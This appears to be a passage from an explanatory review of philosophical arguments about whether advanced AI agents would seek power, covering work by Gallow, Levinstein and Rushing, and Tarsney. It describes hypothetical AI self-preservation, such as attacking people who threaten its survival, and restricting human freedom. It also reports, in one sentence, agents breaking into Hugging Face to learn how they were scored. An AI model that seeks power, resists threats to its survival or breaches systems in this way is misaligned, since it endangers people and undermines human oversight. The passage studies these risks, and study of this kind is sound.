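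Gallow doubts that the result supports the argument from unpredictability. A future without people might not be more predictable. Even if it were, removing them could leave a lot to chance, because the agent would have to predict how they would resist. The bias is also small. In Gallow's comparison, someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

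He also finds that an agent with random desires tends to make choices that lead to further choices. A commenter on his draft argued that this matters more than his comparison of individual plans. Even if any two complete plans might be equally likely to be better, almost all the best plans could begin with improving technology or gathering resources, because an agent can use these later for whatever it wants. Gallow replied that more plans may begin with gaining power, but that such plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect was larger. The commenter answered with a hypothetical world where nothing is left to chance and every first step leaves the same number of later choices. Even there, better technology would let the agent change more at each later step. This shows that gaining power can be useful for reasons that neither of Gallow's two biases captures.

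### Power as a plan that survives surprises

An agent can also prepare for an unpredictable world without controlling it. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish control over resources that matter to humanity from what they call goal-robust power, the ability to achieve a goal in many circumstances. For example, a traveller with enough money for a taxi can still reach the airport if the bus breaks down. They argue that capable agents will generally want this kind of power for distant goals, but that it needn't involve taking resources from people.

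Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI trying to calculate as many digits of π as possible might do better to preserve an economy that can replace chip factories and improve their designs than to seize the world's existing factories. It might also want people around to trade with, especially if it had no physical presence of its own. But it might attack people if it thought they threatened its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a material they also needed. Levinstein and Rushing conclude that nobody can say how dangerous an AI's search for power would be without knowing its goals and abilities. They estimate a 25 percent probability that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

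Robust plans can still restrict people. An AI that depended on a human economy would have reason to prevent wars and strikes, and it might prevent them by limiting what people could do. Gathering information can also harm people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, seemed to METR to be trying mainly to understand how they were scored.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the argument for power-seeking. It concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power helps with many goals, but that the claim may not predict much, because one can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Likewise, in the status quo example, the maxmin and Bayesian agents disagree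 about the untried bid but both take the reliable one.

But that example assumes that control is worth 10 to the agent and the status quo only 6. An AI that wanted people to run their own affairs might value control at less than 6. It would then prefer a status quo that was sure to go well, even if an attempt to take control were certain to succeed.
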